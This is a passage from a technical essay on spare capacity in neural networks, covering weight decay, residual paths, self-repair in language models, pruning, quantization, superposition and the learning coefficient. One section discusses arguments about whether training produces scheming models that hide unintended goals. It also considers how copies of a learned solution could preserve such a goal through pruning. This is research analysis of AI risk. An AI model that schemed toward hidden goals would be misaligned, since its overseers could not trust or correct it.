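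### Why copying can be cheap

In plain gradient descent, weight decay has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A simple calculation of how much a copy adds to that sum suggests why copies can survive weight decay.

Suppose first that the earlier layers already supply k identical features, and that the output needs a total weight of w on them. Using one feature costs w². Spreading the weight evenly gives each feature w/k, and the cost becomes

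k × (w/k)² = w²/k

If a total weight of w = 2 is split equally among copies of a feature, the sum of squared weights is 4 with one copy, 2 with two and 1 with four. Weight decay therefore favours using every available copy, with equal weights.

The copies also have input weights, however, which the first sum left out. Take a neuron with input weights a and output weight w, whose contribution to the output is w × max(0, a·x). Replace it with k neurons, each with input weights a/√k and output weight w/√k. Each then contributes 1/k of the original amount, so together they compute the same thing. The penalty is

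k × (|a|²/k + w²/k) = |a|² + w²

which is exactly what the single neuron cost. The mail filter's detector and twin have an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1 each, so their four squared weights add up to 4. A single neuron with input weight √2 and output weight √2 computes the same total, 2 × Link, and also costs 2 + 2 = 4.

So weight decay neither favors nor penalizes copying a whole neuron, but it does penalize a neuron that doesn't lower the training loss on any example. The filter's exception neuron would be such a neuron if training included no messages of the kind it handles. Its weights add 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 to the penalty, not counting its threshold. The training loss maintains copies because the network uses all of them. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect spare capacity to fill with copies of one solution rather than with competing solutions.

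The argument shows that copies are possible under weight decay, but not that training will produce them. It holds exactly for plain networks like the mail filter, but modern image classifiers also rescale the signals between layers, which changes how weight decay affects the input weights. It also doesn't rule out a second function that some training examples reward.

### Many short paths through a deep network

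Networks can also be redundant in depth. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

output = input + f(input)

Two blocks in a row turn an input y₀ into

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

In a residual network with two blocks, the signal can pass through both blocks, through either one alone, or around both, which makes four paths. Each additional block doubles the number, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) used these multiple paths to explain why residual networks tolerate damage well in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*.

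Veit et al. (2016) deleted single layers from trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. In a 15-layer version of VGG, where every layer feeds only the next, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting one block made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that shrink the image. VGG has only one path from input to output, so deleting any layer breaks it, while deleting a residual block leaves half of the network's paths intact. When they deleted more blocks or reordered them, the error rose smoothly, as an ensemble's error does when it loses members.

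Most of these paths contribute little to training. More than 95% of them go through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with path length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. To check this, Veit and colleagues trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each step, so that it learned mainly from short paths. Its error was 5.96%, about the same as the full network's 6.10%.

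The paths aren't copies, though, because they share blocks and each block makes its own small correction to the signal. After ten deletions the error was around 20%, about three times that of an undamaged network, and after twenty the performance dropped severely. Veit and colleagues' formula for the surviving paths helps explain this. Of the paths that go through exactly five blocks, about 34% survive ten deletions and 9% survive twenty. The network can lose a single block because the remaining blocks still make most of the corrections, not because another block makes the same one.

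*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) did find that very wide or very deep image classifiers contain long runs of layers with nearly the same internal representation. These runs appeared when the network was large for the amount of training data, and they mostly preserved and passed on a single dominant pattern of activity. Networks of different sizes learned similar representations outside these runs, but the representations inside them differed from network to network, even between networks of the same design that started from different random weights.

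That complicates the idea of copies of *one* solution, because although the layers within a network duplicate each other, the data don't fully determine what they duplicate. A single repeated pattern arguably still leaves little room for anything elaborate, but the part of the network with the most surplus also depended most on chance.

### Duplicates in language models

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, reported very high redundancy in BERT and XLNet, two small language models with 9,984 neurons each by their count. They recorded every neuron's output on about 44,000 words and grouped neurons whose outputs were correlated. Then they kept one random neuron from each group and trained simple classifiers on the outputs of the kept neurons. On average across eleven language tasks, classifiers using 15% of BERT's neurons, or 8% of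 XLNet's, did as well as classifiers using all of them.

These figures show less duplication than they seem to. At the setting that produced them, the method could group neurons whose outputs had a correlation of only about 0.3. At that level, one neuron accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the other, so they are hardly copies. The classifiers were also new and learned to use whatever neurons remained, while BERT itself never had to run without the rest. Dalvi and colleagues also report that at least 92% of neurons are redundant for any given task, but this includes neurons that are merely irrelevant to that task, and a neuron that does nothing for part-of-speech tagging may well do something else.

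Deleting parts of a model as it runs is a more direct test. In a language model, as in a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model turns the final total into a score for every possible next word. Researchers can therefore work out how much a layer's output directly raises the score of the chosen word. If they delete the layer, the score should fall by at least that much, and by more if later layers relied on it.

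In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that replacing a layer's output usually lowers the score of a model's answer by less than that layer had contributed. They tested a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing one layer's output on each prompt with its output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. In the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost score.

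An earlier group had seen something similar and suspected that dropout caused it. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. The Google DeepMind model was trained without dropout, which makes the repair puzzling, since a model in normal use never loses a layer. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may occasionally break parts of the network during training, which would make backups useful then, but they call this conjecture.

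Some of this repair involves no backup. McGrath and colleagues found that the fully connected layers late in the network often lower the leading word's score, but by less when an earlier contribution is removed. Suppose an attention layer adds 1.0 to the score and a later layer subtracts 0.7 in response. If we delete the attention layer, the later layer no longer subtracts the 0.7, so the score falls by only 0.3. This looks like 70% repair, but no other part has taken over the deleted layer's function. At layer 23 of 32, where later changes tracked the lost contribution most closely, almost all of the response came from fully connected layers.

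Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on general text rather than factual prompts. Their models came from several families and ranged from small ones such as GPT-2 Small to Llama-7B, which has 7 billion weights. They measured repair as

repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right word's score and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

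They traced part of the effect to LayerNorm, a step that divides the running total by a measure of its size before the model reads off the scores. Deleting a head usually makes the total smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, and all the remaining scores grow. With S for the divisor before the deletion and S′ for the divisor after it,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

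Suppose the old score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, a smaller drop than 0.5, although no other part of the network behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but warn that the figure is only a rough guide.

They also found individual neurons that behave like the subtracting layers. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases where that head mattered most. The neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the words.

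The clearest candidates for real duplicates are the "backup" heads. Some attention heads copy the right name from earlier in a sentence, and when researchers delete them, certain heads in later layers start copying the name instead. But on more varied text, Rushing and Nanda saw the backup heads copying names with nothing deleted. They speculate that each layer refines a running guess at the next word, so a head acts whenever earlier heads haven't already done its kind of job. On this account, the backup heads are ordinary parts with overlapping skills that look inactive when tested on one kind of sentence. Other heads, including those that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, don't seem to have backups.

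In *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*, Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026) connected speech recognizers to six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights, then deleted runs of layers that barely changed the model's internal representation. They could remove much the same layers whether the input was text or speech, and whether the task was transcription or translation. So the redundancy seems to belong to the language model itself rather than to one task, which fits the idea that these layers do general work that other layers can cover.

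But the deletions did substantial damage until Moumen and colleagues trained the models further. Without this training, the error rate often rose by more than half. In a model with 7 billion weights, they removed 28.6% of the layers. The word error rate rose from 2.01% to 5.93% when they retrained only the layer after the gap, but only to 2.36% when they also retrained the connection to the speech recognizer. Part of the damage may come from feeding a layer inputs unlike those it was trained on, so this doesn't prove that the deleted layers had a distinct function. Similarity between layers was also a poor guide to what could be removed. After some extra training on speech, this model's layers looked more alike, yet Moumen and colleagues could remove only 17.9% of them within the same limit on errors. Studies that infer duplication from similar activity, such as Dalvi and colleagues', may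 have the same problem.

### From copies to an argument against scheming

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* uses several findings about capacity to argue that training is very unlikely to produce schemers. Belrose and Pope point out that a larger network can represent more of the functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere, so if training picked at random from the functions that fit, larger networks should do worse on new data. In practice, wider networks usually do better and never do worse, as long as engineers adjust the starting weights and learning rate to the width.

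Clones are one possible explanation for why wider networks are more accurate. In Doimo and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of Wide ResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 test images rose from 93.4% with 64 neurons in the last layer to 96.1% with 512. If the extra neurons are noisy copies of the same features, the wider network has learned the same solution as the smaller one and is more accurate because it averages out the noise.

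Belrose and Pope also cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on new data. The resulting networks got nearly all the training examples right but fewer than 53% of the new ones, where guessing would get 50%. Their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network, which got 98.5% of the new examples right. So networks have ample capacity for bad solutions, but ordinary training still avoids them.

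Belrose and Pope base their other point on the ensemble picture. If a deep network is really an ensemble of shallower ones, it may not be able to carry out long chains of reasoning in one pass. Scheming seems to need such chains, because a schemer has to keep working out how good behaviour serves its goal. Based on these points and on arguments unrelated to capacity, they put the chance that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

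Demski also described a large network as an ensemble, but of rival hypotheses, some of them deceptive. The members of Doimo and colleagues' ensemble agree as far as ordinary data can show. Their experiments support this agreement in the last layer of networks that have fitted their training data, but provide less evidence about earlier layers and no direct evidence about rival hypotheses that have no effect until an unusual input arrives.

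The argument from shallowness seems weaker than it sounds. The short paths that Veit and colleagues found were 5 to 17 blocks long, or about 10 to 34 layers. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the language models that Moumen and colleagues pruned, has 32 layers. Layers in language models and image classifiers aren't equivalent, but these paths aren't too short for reasoning with several steps. Language models can also write out intermediate steps and read them back, so the depth of one pass doesn't limit the length of a chain of thought.

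One commenter under the essay pointed out a more basic problem with the argument from good generalization. Good scores on new data rule out a model that has memorized its examples, because such a model fails on new ones, but not a schemer, whose reason for giving the right answers in training applies equally to new examples of the same kind. Another commenter mentioned a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. The first commenter thought such a program was far too simple to scheme, so its good behaviour tells us little about models that could.

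The existence of copies does not show what kind of solution training repeats. If the learned solution includes a goal nobody chose, every copy that can reproduce a layer will also contain whatever part of that goal the layer holds. Pruning the surplus would then leave the goal in place, and a larger network would pursue it more consistently.

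## How much spare capacity large language models have

Doimo and colleagues found clones only in networks that had learned their training examples perfectly, and no language model comes close to that. There is always more in the text to learn, so training could put almost any spare weight to some use. People who hold the third view therefore expect large language models to have much less spare capacity than reports of 50% pruning suggest. They think most of the removable weights do something and that the usual tests are too easy or too narrow to show it.

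### Removing half the weights

Most pruning results for language models use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word):

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives that token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity is better.

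Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, deleted half of the 175 billion weights in Meta's OPT-175B without retraining it. Their method adjusts the remaining weights as it goes to compensate. Perplexity on Wikipedia text barely changed. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) did about as well with a simpler rule called Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the lowest products. Wanda would therefore delete a weight of 1 with inputs around 2 before a weight of 0.1 with inputs around 50.

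Other researchers removed whole layers. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) deleted the layers that changed the model's running total least. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) found that, with a little retraining, they could remove up to half the layers of some models before scores on question-answering tests fell much.

Deleting layers has degraded newer models more. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) grouped layers with similar internal representations and spread the deletions across the groups. The table shows their results for three of their five models alongside the older results. None of these models was retrained after pruning.

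| Model | Removed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (SparseGPT) | 50% of weights | perplexity | 8.35 | 8.21 |
| Llama-7B (Wanda) | 50% of weights | perplexity | 7.26 | 7.26 |
| Llama-2-13B (ShortGPT) | 25% of layers | exam questions (MMLU) | about 55% | about 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Yun and colleagues) | 22% of layers | perplexity | 8.5 | 42.0 |
| | | nine multiple-choice tests | 67.8% | 57.2% |
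| OLMo-3-7B (Yun and colleagues) | 22% of layers | perplexity | 14.3 | 24.8 |
| | | nine multiple-choice tests | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-14B (Yun and colleagues) | 28% of layers | perplexity | 12.1 | 37.4 |
| | | nine multiple-choice tests | 71.2% | 52.8% |

The multiple-choice scores understate the damage from the deletions. Four of the nine tests offer two options and the other five mostly offer four, so guessing would get about 36%. Qwen3-14B scored 35 points above guessing before the deletions and 17 points above it afterwards, so it lost about half of its measured ability. The damage also grows suddenly as more layers are removed. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity was 67 after the ShortGPT rule removed seven layers and more than 2,000 after it removed nine.

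Which layers are surplus depends on whether performance is measured by perplexity or by multiple-choice score. Yun and colleagues compared their method of choosing seven layers to delete from Llama-3.1-8B with an older method, which deletes the layers whose removal raises perplexity least. The older method gave lower perplexity, 18.6 against 42.0, but a worse multiple-choice score, 49.4% against 57.2%.

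### Mathematics fails before multiple choice

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are a harder test. In *From LLMs to LRMs*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with extra training in following instructions and the other with extra training in writing out its reasoning. They removed layers by four methods, then retrained each model on the kind of data it had learned from before. The table gives the average share of its original score that each model lost.

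| Layers removed | Multiple choice (instruction model) | Short generation tasks (instruction model) | Reasoning tasks (reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 23% | 44% |
| 40% | 25% | 56% | 85% |
| 60% | 41% | 76% | 94% |

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Guessing would score about 36% on these multiple-choice tests, so the 10% loss is about 20% of the score above guessing, which still leaves a large gap. The losses were largest on the hardest tasks. Removing a fifth of the reasoning model's layers cut its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 72% to between 49% and 53%. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the model went from six correct answers to one or none. However, each model was evaluated only on its own tests, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reasoning training from the difficulty of the questions.

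One reason for the gap may be that errors accumulate. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time solves 90% of such problems. If pruning lowers its per-step accuracy to 99.5%, it solves 61%. A test of single steps would show a drop of only 0.4 percentage points. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, so their accuracy on long problems falls less than this calculation implies.

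Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning*, removed 20% of the weights in the layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7.6 billion weights, by deleting neurons from its fully connected layers. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points on MATH-500 and by 14 points on the AIME. When they sorted the MATH-500 problems by the length of the intact model's reasoning, the pruned model lost nothing on the shorter half, 3.2 points on the next group and 10.5 points on the longest fifth. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points but the average chain of thought doubled from 386 to 799 tokens, so a test that recorded only the answers would have missed most of the change.

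Another explanation is that reasoning uses weights that ordinary text leaves inactive. Pruning methods usually score weights by running the model on sample text, called calibration data. *OBC-Prune* (2026) reports that these methods reduce accuracy far more in reasoning models than in conventional ones, because generic calibration text never activates the circuits that form when reinforcement learning (training by reward) teaches a model to reason. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) proposes calibrating on the model's own chains of thought instead, which, according to *OBC-Prune*, recovers much of the lost accuracy. Jing and colleagues calibrated their deletions this way.

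The clearest comparison comes from a method called ReCal, whose results Jing and colleagues report. Its developers chose which neurons to remove from Qwen3-8B in two ways, each time removing a quarter of the model's weights and testing it on the AIME. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 2.2% when they chose neurons by their activity on the prompts alone, and to 25.7% when they used the model's own responses, weighted by the damage that pruning did. Many neurons that looked surplus while the model read a question were therefore in use while it worked out the answer. This is better evidence for the third view than for the accumulation of errors, although both probably play a part.

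Pruning doesn't always damage mathematics first. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Wanda. As sparsity increased from 10% to 20%, the model's score on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell from 68.7% to 43.9%, while its score on GSM8K rose from 59.5% to 72.1%. Deleting more weights shouldn't improve a model's arithmetic, so single results like these seem to contain considerable noise. When they instead used their own method, which gives extra protection to the weights of attention heads whose removal hurts reasoning, the model scored 70.8% on the science questions at 20% sparsity. So a model may lose very little or a great deal at the same sparsity, depending on which weights are removed.

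Ding and colleagues also tested methods that skip parts of the model for each token instead of deleting them permanently. With SkipGPT, one of these methods, the instruction model used only 40% of its weights on an average token and lost less than 5% of its score on multiple choice and short generation. Permanently removing 60% of its layers lowered those scores by 41% and 76%, respectively. Skipping probably did less damage here because each token needs only part of the network, but different tokens need different parts, so a layer that is unnecessary for most tokens can still be needed for others. On the reasoning model, however, SkipGPT failed almost completely, even when it skipped only a fifth of the computation.

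### What retraining hides

Retraining after pruning can make a network look much more redundant than it was. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*, cut three models with 7 to 9 billion weights to about 5 billion each, removing a little at a time and training on mathematics after each cut. They compared this with making the whole cut at once, followed by the same recovery training.

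| Model | GSM8K before | Cut gradually | Cut all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 54.7% | 52.5% | 44.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 70.0% | 70.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.7% | 84.9% | 0% |

The recovery training for Qwen2.5-7B was reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. After the single large cut, the model mostly produced incoherent text, so the training presumably had no good answers to reward. After the gradual cuts, the model recovered almost to its original performance.

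The middle column does not show that these models had 40% of their weights to spare, because the recovery data contained more than a million mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the original models received none of this training. On another mathematics test, the smaller Llama scored 18.5% and the original 16.0%, so the smaller model must have learned something new. The remaining weights may have relearned what the deleted ones did. Results without retraining are therefore better evidence of what the deleted weights were doing, while results with retraining show how many weights a task needs.

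In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) reported both kinds for versions of Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics or programming. They removed neurons from the fully connected layers, starting with those that were less active on the model's speciality than on ordinary questions and conversation. They tested mathematical skill with GSM8K and programming skill with HumanEval, a set of short coding problems.

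| Model | Intact | 20% of neurons removed | Then fine-tuned | 35% removed | Then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion weights | 94% | 86% | 88% | 58% | 74% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 84% | 69% | 74% | 22% | 51% |
| Programming, 7 billion | 85% | 66% | 78% | 43% | 68% |
| Programming, 1.5 billion | 63% | 33% | 45% | 7% | 31% |

The losses grew faster beyond 15% to 20%. Fine-tuning recovered much of the loss but never all of it. The accuracy scores again did not reflect some of the damage. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model still got 69% of the problems right, but on 99.7% of them it failed to stop properly or repeated itself, often after it had already given the correct answer.

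These neurons were unnecessary only for the model's speciality. Siam and colleagues picked them partly because they were more active on conversation, so many of them presumably helped the model converse.

### A few weights that matter most

Percentages also don't show how unevenly importance is spread among weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting a single weight can ruin a model. In Llama-7B, removing one weight raised perplexity roughly a thousandfold and reduced multiple-choice scores to the level of guessing. Deleting some 7,000 other unusually large weights did far less harm. The one weight is in an early fully connected layer and produces a huge value in the running total. Later layers depend on that value.

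Researchers have found a similar concentration when removing layers. In *PCC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how the running total changes between layers. In Llama-2-7B, this total is a list of 4,096 numbers for each token, called channels, and about 20 of them changed far more than the rest. After removing layers, they fitted a scale and a shift to just 0.5% of the channels at the gap. Across four models, this improved perplexity by about 41% on average when the deleted layers were adjacent. Much of the harm from removing layers therefore comes from a mismatch where the remaining layers meet, so judging the deleted layers by the perplexity after deletion overestimates their contribution.

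Siam and colleagues did the opposite, first deleting the neurons most specific to a model's speciality. Removing about 10% of them made performance collapse, whereas removing 10% of the least specific neurons lowered the larger mathematics model's score by only a few points. Sheth and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in attention heads. A few heads in Llama-3 mattered a great deal for reasoning problems, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 made almost no difference when masked one at a time. As with weights, masking heads one at a time doesn't show what would happen if they were all masked together.

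A model can have many weights that matter little and a few that are essential. The weights in between are more interesting for the question of unintended goals, because each may contribute a little to several functions.

### Storing more features than neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. The paper suggests that the networks we see may be noisy simulations of larger, sparser networks. If so, a language model has little spare room, and its features share neurons because there are too few for each feature to have its own.

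Take three features, A, B and C, and only two hidden units, whose values may be negative here. Each feature adds a fixed pair of numbers to the units:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The pairs point in three directions, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each unit's value by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the two products, and replaces a negative result with zero.

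| Features in the input | Units | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The network recovers any single feature exactly. That feature also adds −0.5 to each of the other two readings, but the network removes this by replacing negative numbers with zero. When two features are active together, they interfere, and the network recovers each at half strength.

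This trade-off is worthwhile when features rarely occur together. If each feature appears in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then among inputs that contain any feature, only about one in a hundred contains more than one. If each appears in half of all inputs, more than half of the inputs with any feature contain several and come out garbled. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained toy networks, which gave separate directions to the most important features and ignored the rest when features were common, but represented more features than they had dimensions when features were rare. Most properties of text are rare. Few sentences, for example, are about tax law or chess openings.

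Deleting the second unit leaves the output for input A at (1, 0, 0). Inputs B and C both become −0.5 in the remaining unit and both produce the output (0, 0.25, 0.25), so the network can no longer distinguish them. The second unit is surplus on a test that contains only A, but it carries all the information that distinguishes B from C.

Superposition makes pruning results harder to interpret, because each neuron helps represent many features and no group of neurons is unused. Removing a neuron adds a little interference to many features. Common features have a wide margin and survive, but a rare feature with a faint signal may not. Pruning does tend to harm unusual examples most. By contrast, in Doimo and colleagues' networks, many neurons together represented each feature. Deleting a random neuron has little visible effect in either case, so that result can't show which arrangement a network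 uses.

The evidence for superposition is less direct in large models than in the toy networks. Single neurons in real language models often respond to several unrelated things, as superposition predicts, but that doesn't show how much of their capacity the models use.

### Bits per weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, or 14 billion bits for a model with 7 billion weights. They trained models on invented biographies, whose facts a model could get right only by memorizing them. The models reached 2 bits per weight only when each fact appeared many times in training, about a thousand in the main experiments. Storing each weight in 8 bits left this capacity intact, but storing it in 4 bits lowered it to about 0.7 bits per weight.

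Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. Describing 100 coin flips takes 100 bits. If a trained model gives the exact sequence a probability of 2^−30, someone with the model needs only 30 bits to describe it, so the other 70 must be stored in the model. The total stored across the training set stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight as more data was added. This is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, partly because it counts any stored information, while theirs counts facts that the model could retrieve.

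Developers usually store weights in 16 bits, so by either estimate most of those bits are surplus, which explains why quantization works so well. But a weight can be essential even if most of its bits aren't. Pruning removes surplus weights and quantization removes surplus bits within each weight, and a network may have many of one and few of the other.

The ceiling also gives a rough idea of how little a language model can store compared with the data it sees. At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama-3-8B could memorize at most about 29 billion bits, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves around one five-hundredth of a bit per token. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized examples until they reached capacity, then relied more on general patterns as the data grew. So if a model like Llama-3-8B has unused storage, the reason can't be that it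 ran out of things to learn. Gradient descent may not use every weight efficiently, or most facts may appear too rarely to leave a lasting trace.

### Model size and training data

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how quantization damage depends on size and data. They trained more than 465 small models and fitted a formula for the extra loss after someone reduces a finished model to P bits per weight:

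extra loss ≈ C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights, and C, a, b and c are positive constants. More training data makes the damage larger, and more weights make it smaller. If a and b are both one half, four times the data doubles the damage, four times the weights halves it, and multiplying both by four leaves it unchanged.

Extra training data improves the unquantized model by less and less, while the damage from quantization keeps growing. Kumar and colleagues concluded that beyond some point, more training makes the quantized model worse. They checked the formula on models of up to 1.7 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

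Pruning results fit the same pattern. Meta trained all sizes of OPT on the same text, about 180 billion tokens. That is more than 1,400 tokens per weight for the smallest model, which has 125 million weights, and about one per weight for the largest. When Frantar and Alistarh removed half of each model's weights, the smallest model's perplexity rose from 27.7 to 36.9, while the largest model's did not rise. In Siam and colleagues' experiments, removing 35% of the neurons lowered the larger mathematics model's score by 39% and the smaller one's by 73%. Developers often train the different sizes of a model family on much the same data, so the smaller model may have lost more because it was trained on more tokens per weight.

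Spare capacity therefore grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of training data, when the other stays the same. Developers usually increase both, so the result depends on the ratio of training tokens to weights. OPT-175B, the source of the most striking early figure, had an unusually low ratio. Llama-3-8B has nearly 1,900 tokens per weight, which may be one reason why removing layers has damaged recent models of its size so badly. The comparison is imperfect because these models also differ in design and the researchers removed different parts of them. Outsiders can't calculate the ratio for the largest commercial models, because the developers publish neither the number of weights nor the number of training tokens.

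### The local learning coefficient

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, approached the same question by measuring how many nearby settings of the weights work about as well as the trained one. Take a trained network and a tolerance ε. Around the trained weights there is a region of settings whose loss is at most ε higher, and V(ε) is its volume. As the tolerance shrinks, so does the region:

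V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (The full formula also has a logarithmic factor, which matters less.) Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so a low coefficient means the region shrinks slowly and the network has a lot of slack.

The case with only two weights is easy to work out. Let x and y be the weights' distances from their trained values.

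| How much the loss rises | Region within the tolerance | Halving ε divides its area by | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² (both weights matter) | a disc | 2 | 1 |
| x² (the second weight is idle) | a strip | 1.41 | 1/2 |
| (x + y)² (the weights do the same job) | a diagonal strip | 1.41 | 1/2 |
| x⁴ (second weight idle, first one loosely fixed) | a strip | 1.19 | 1/4 |

In the second row, for example, the loss stays within ε as long as x is between −√ε and √ε, so the width of the strip is proportional to ε^(1/2). In a network of d weights that all matter independently, as in the first row, λ is d/2. Each idle or duplicate weight lowers λ by 1/2.

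The link to compression is that quantization moves each weight to the nearest point on a grid. If the region is large, a coarse grid still has a point inside it. Urdshals and colleagues derive the number of bits that each weight needs, roughly, as

bits per weight ≈ (λ / d) × log₂(1/ε)

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same text in the same order, using models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model throughout training, so the researchers could follow the coefficient over time. Nobody can calculate it exactly for networks this large, so they estimated it by letting the weights drift randomly near their trained values and recording how much the loss rose on average. If most weights have little slack, the loss rises quickly.

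The coefficient rose smoothly during training in all but the three smallest models, and compressibility fell as it rose. For each saved copy, Urdshals and colleagues found the smallest number of distinct values per weight that kept the loss within 0.5 of the original. This number rose almost linearly with the coefficient for much of training. The models therefore had less and less spare capacity as they learned, which agrees with Kumar and colleagues' formula and with the third view.

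The study's clearest result was for quantization. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the share of weights that each model needed to keep mostly rose as well, though it levelled off late in training for the largest model. When they removed random attention heads and retrained, the curves were so jagged that they didn't compare them with the coefficient. The study is therefore good evidence about spare numerical precision, but only indirect evidence about spare components.

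A tolerance of 0.5 is also generous, since it lets perplexity rise by about 65%, though stricter and looser tolerances gave similar curves. The coefficient estimates depend on the settings of the random drift and may be systematically off. Because all the Pythia models learned from the same text, the larger ones had far fewer training tokens per weight than most recent models. The largest one tested had seen about 27 tokens per weight by the last checkpoint that Urdshals and colleagues used, so for models of that size the trend would have to continue far past that ratio to apply to Llama-3-8B.

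The coefficient can't distinguish idle weights from duplicate ones, as the second and third rows of the table show. The estimate uses only the loss on a sample of text, so it also counts dormant weights as slack, and the mail filter's exception neuron could have a saliency of zero.

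## What is lost when removable weights are removed

Deleting weights and comparing the network's answers one by one might distinguish idle weights from duplicate or dormant ones, which the loss can't do. If the deleted weights were idle, or exact copies of weights that remain, the network should answer every input as it did before. If they were dormant, some answers should change on inputs that the usual tests leave out. The noisy copies that Doimo and colleagues found are a less clear case, because deleting some of them makes the average of the rest a little less steady, which should flip a few close decisions.

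Accuracy hides these differences because it is a balance of gains and losses:

change in accuracy = share of answers that become right − share that become wrong

A classifier whose accuracy falls from 76% to 75% after pruning may have lost one correct answer in a hundred, or it may have lost ten and gained nine, which is a larger change in behavior with the same score. Accuracy also barely reflects behavior on rare inputs. If a dormant structure matters on one input in 100,000, a test of 50,000 inputs has about a 40% chance of including any such input, and a single changed answer would move the score by only 0.002 percentage points.

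### Which images change

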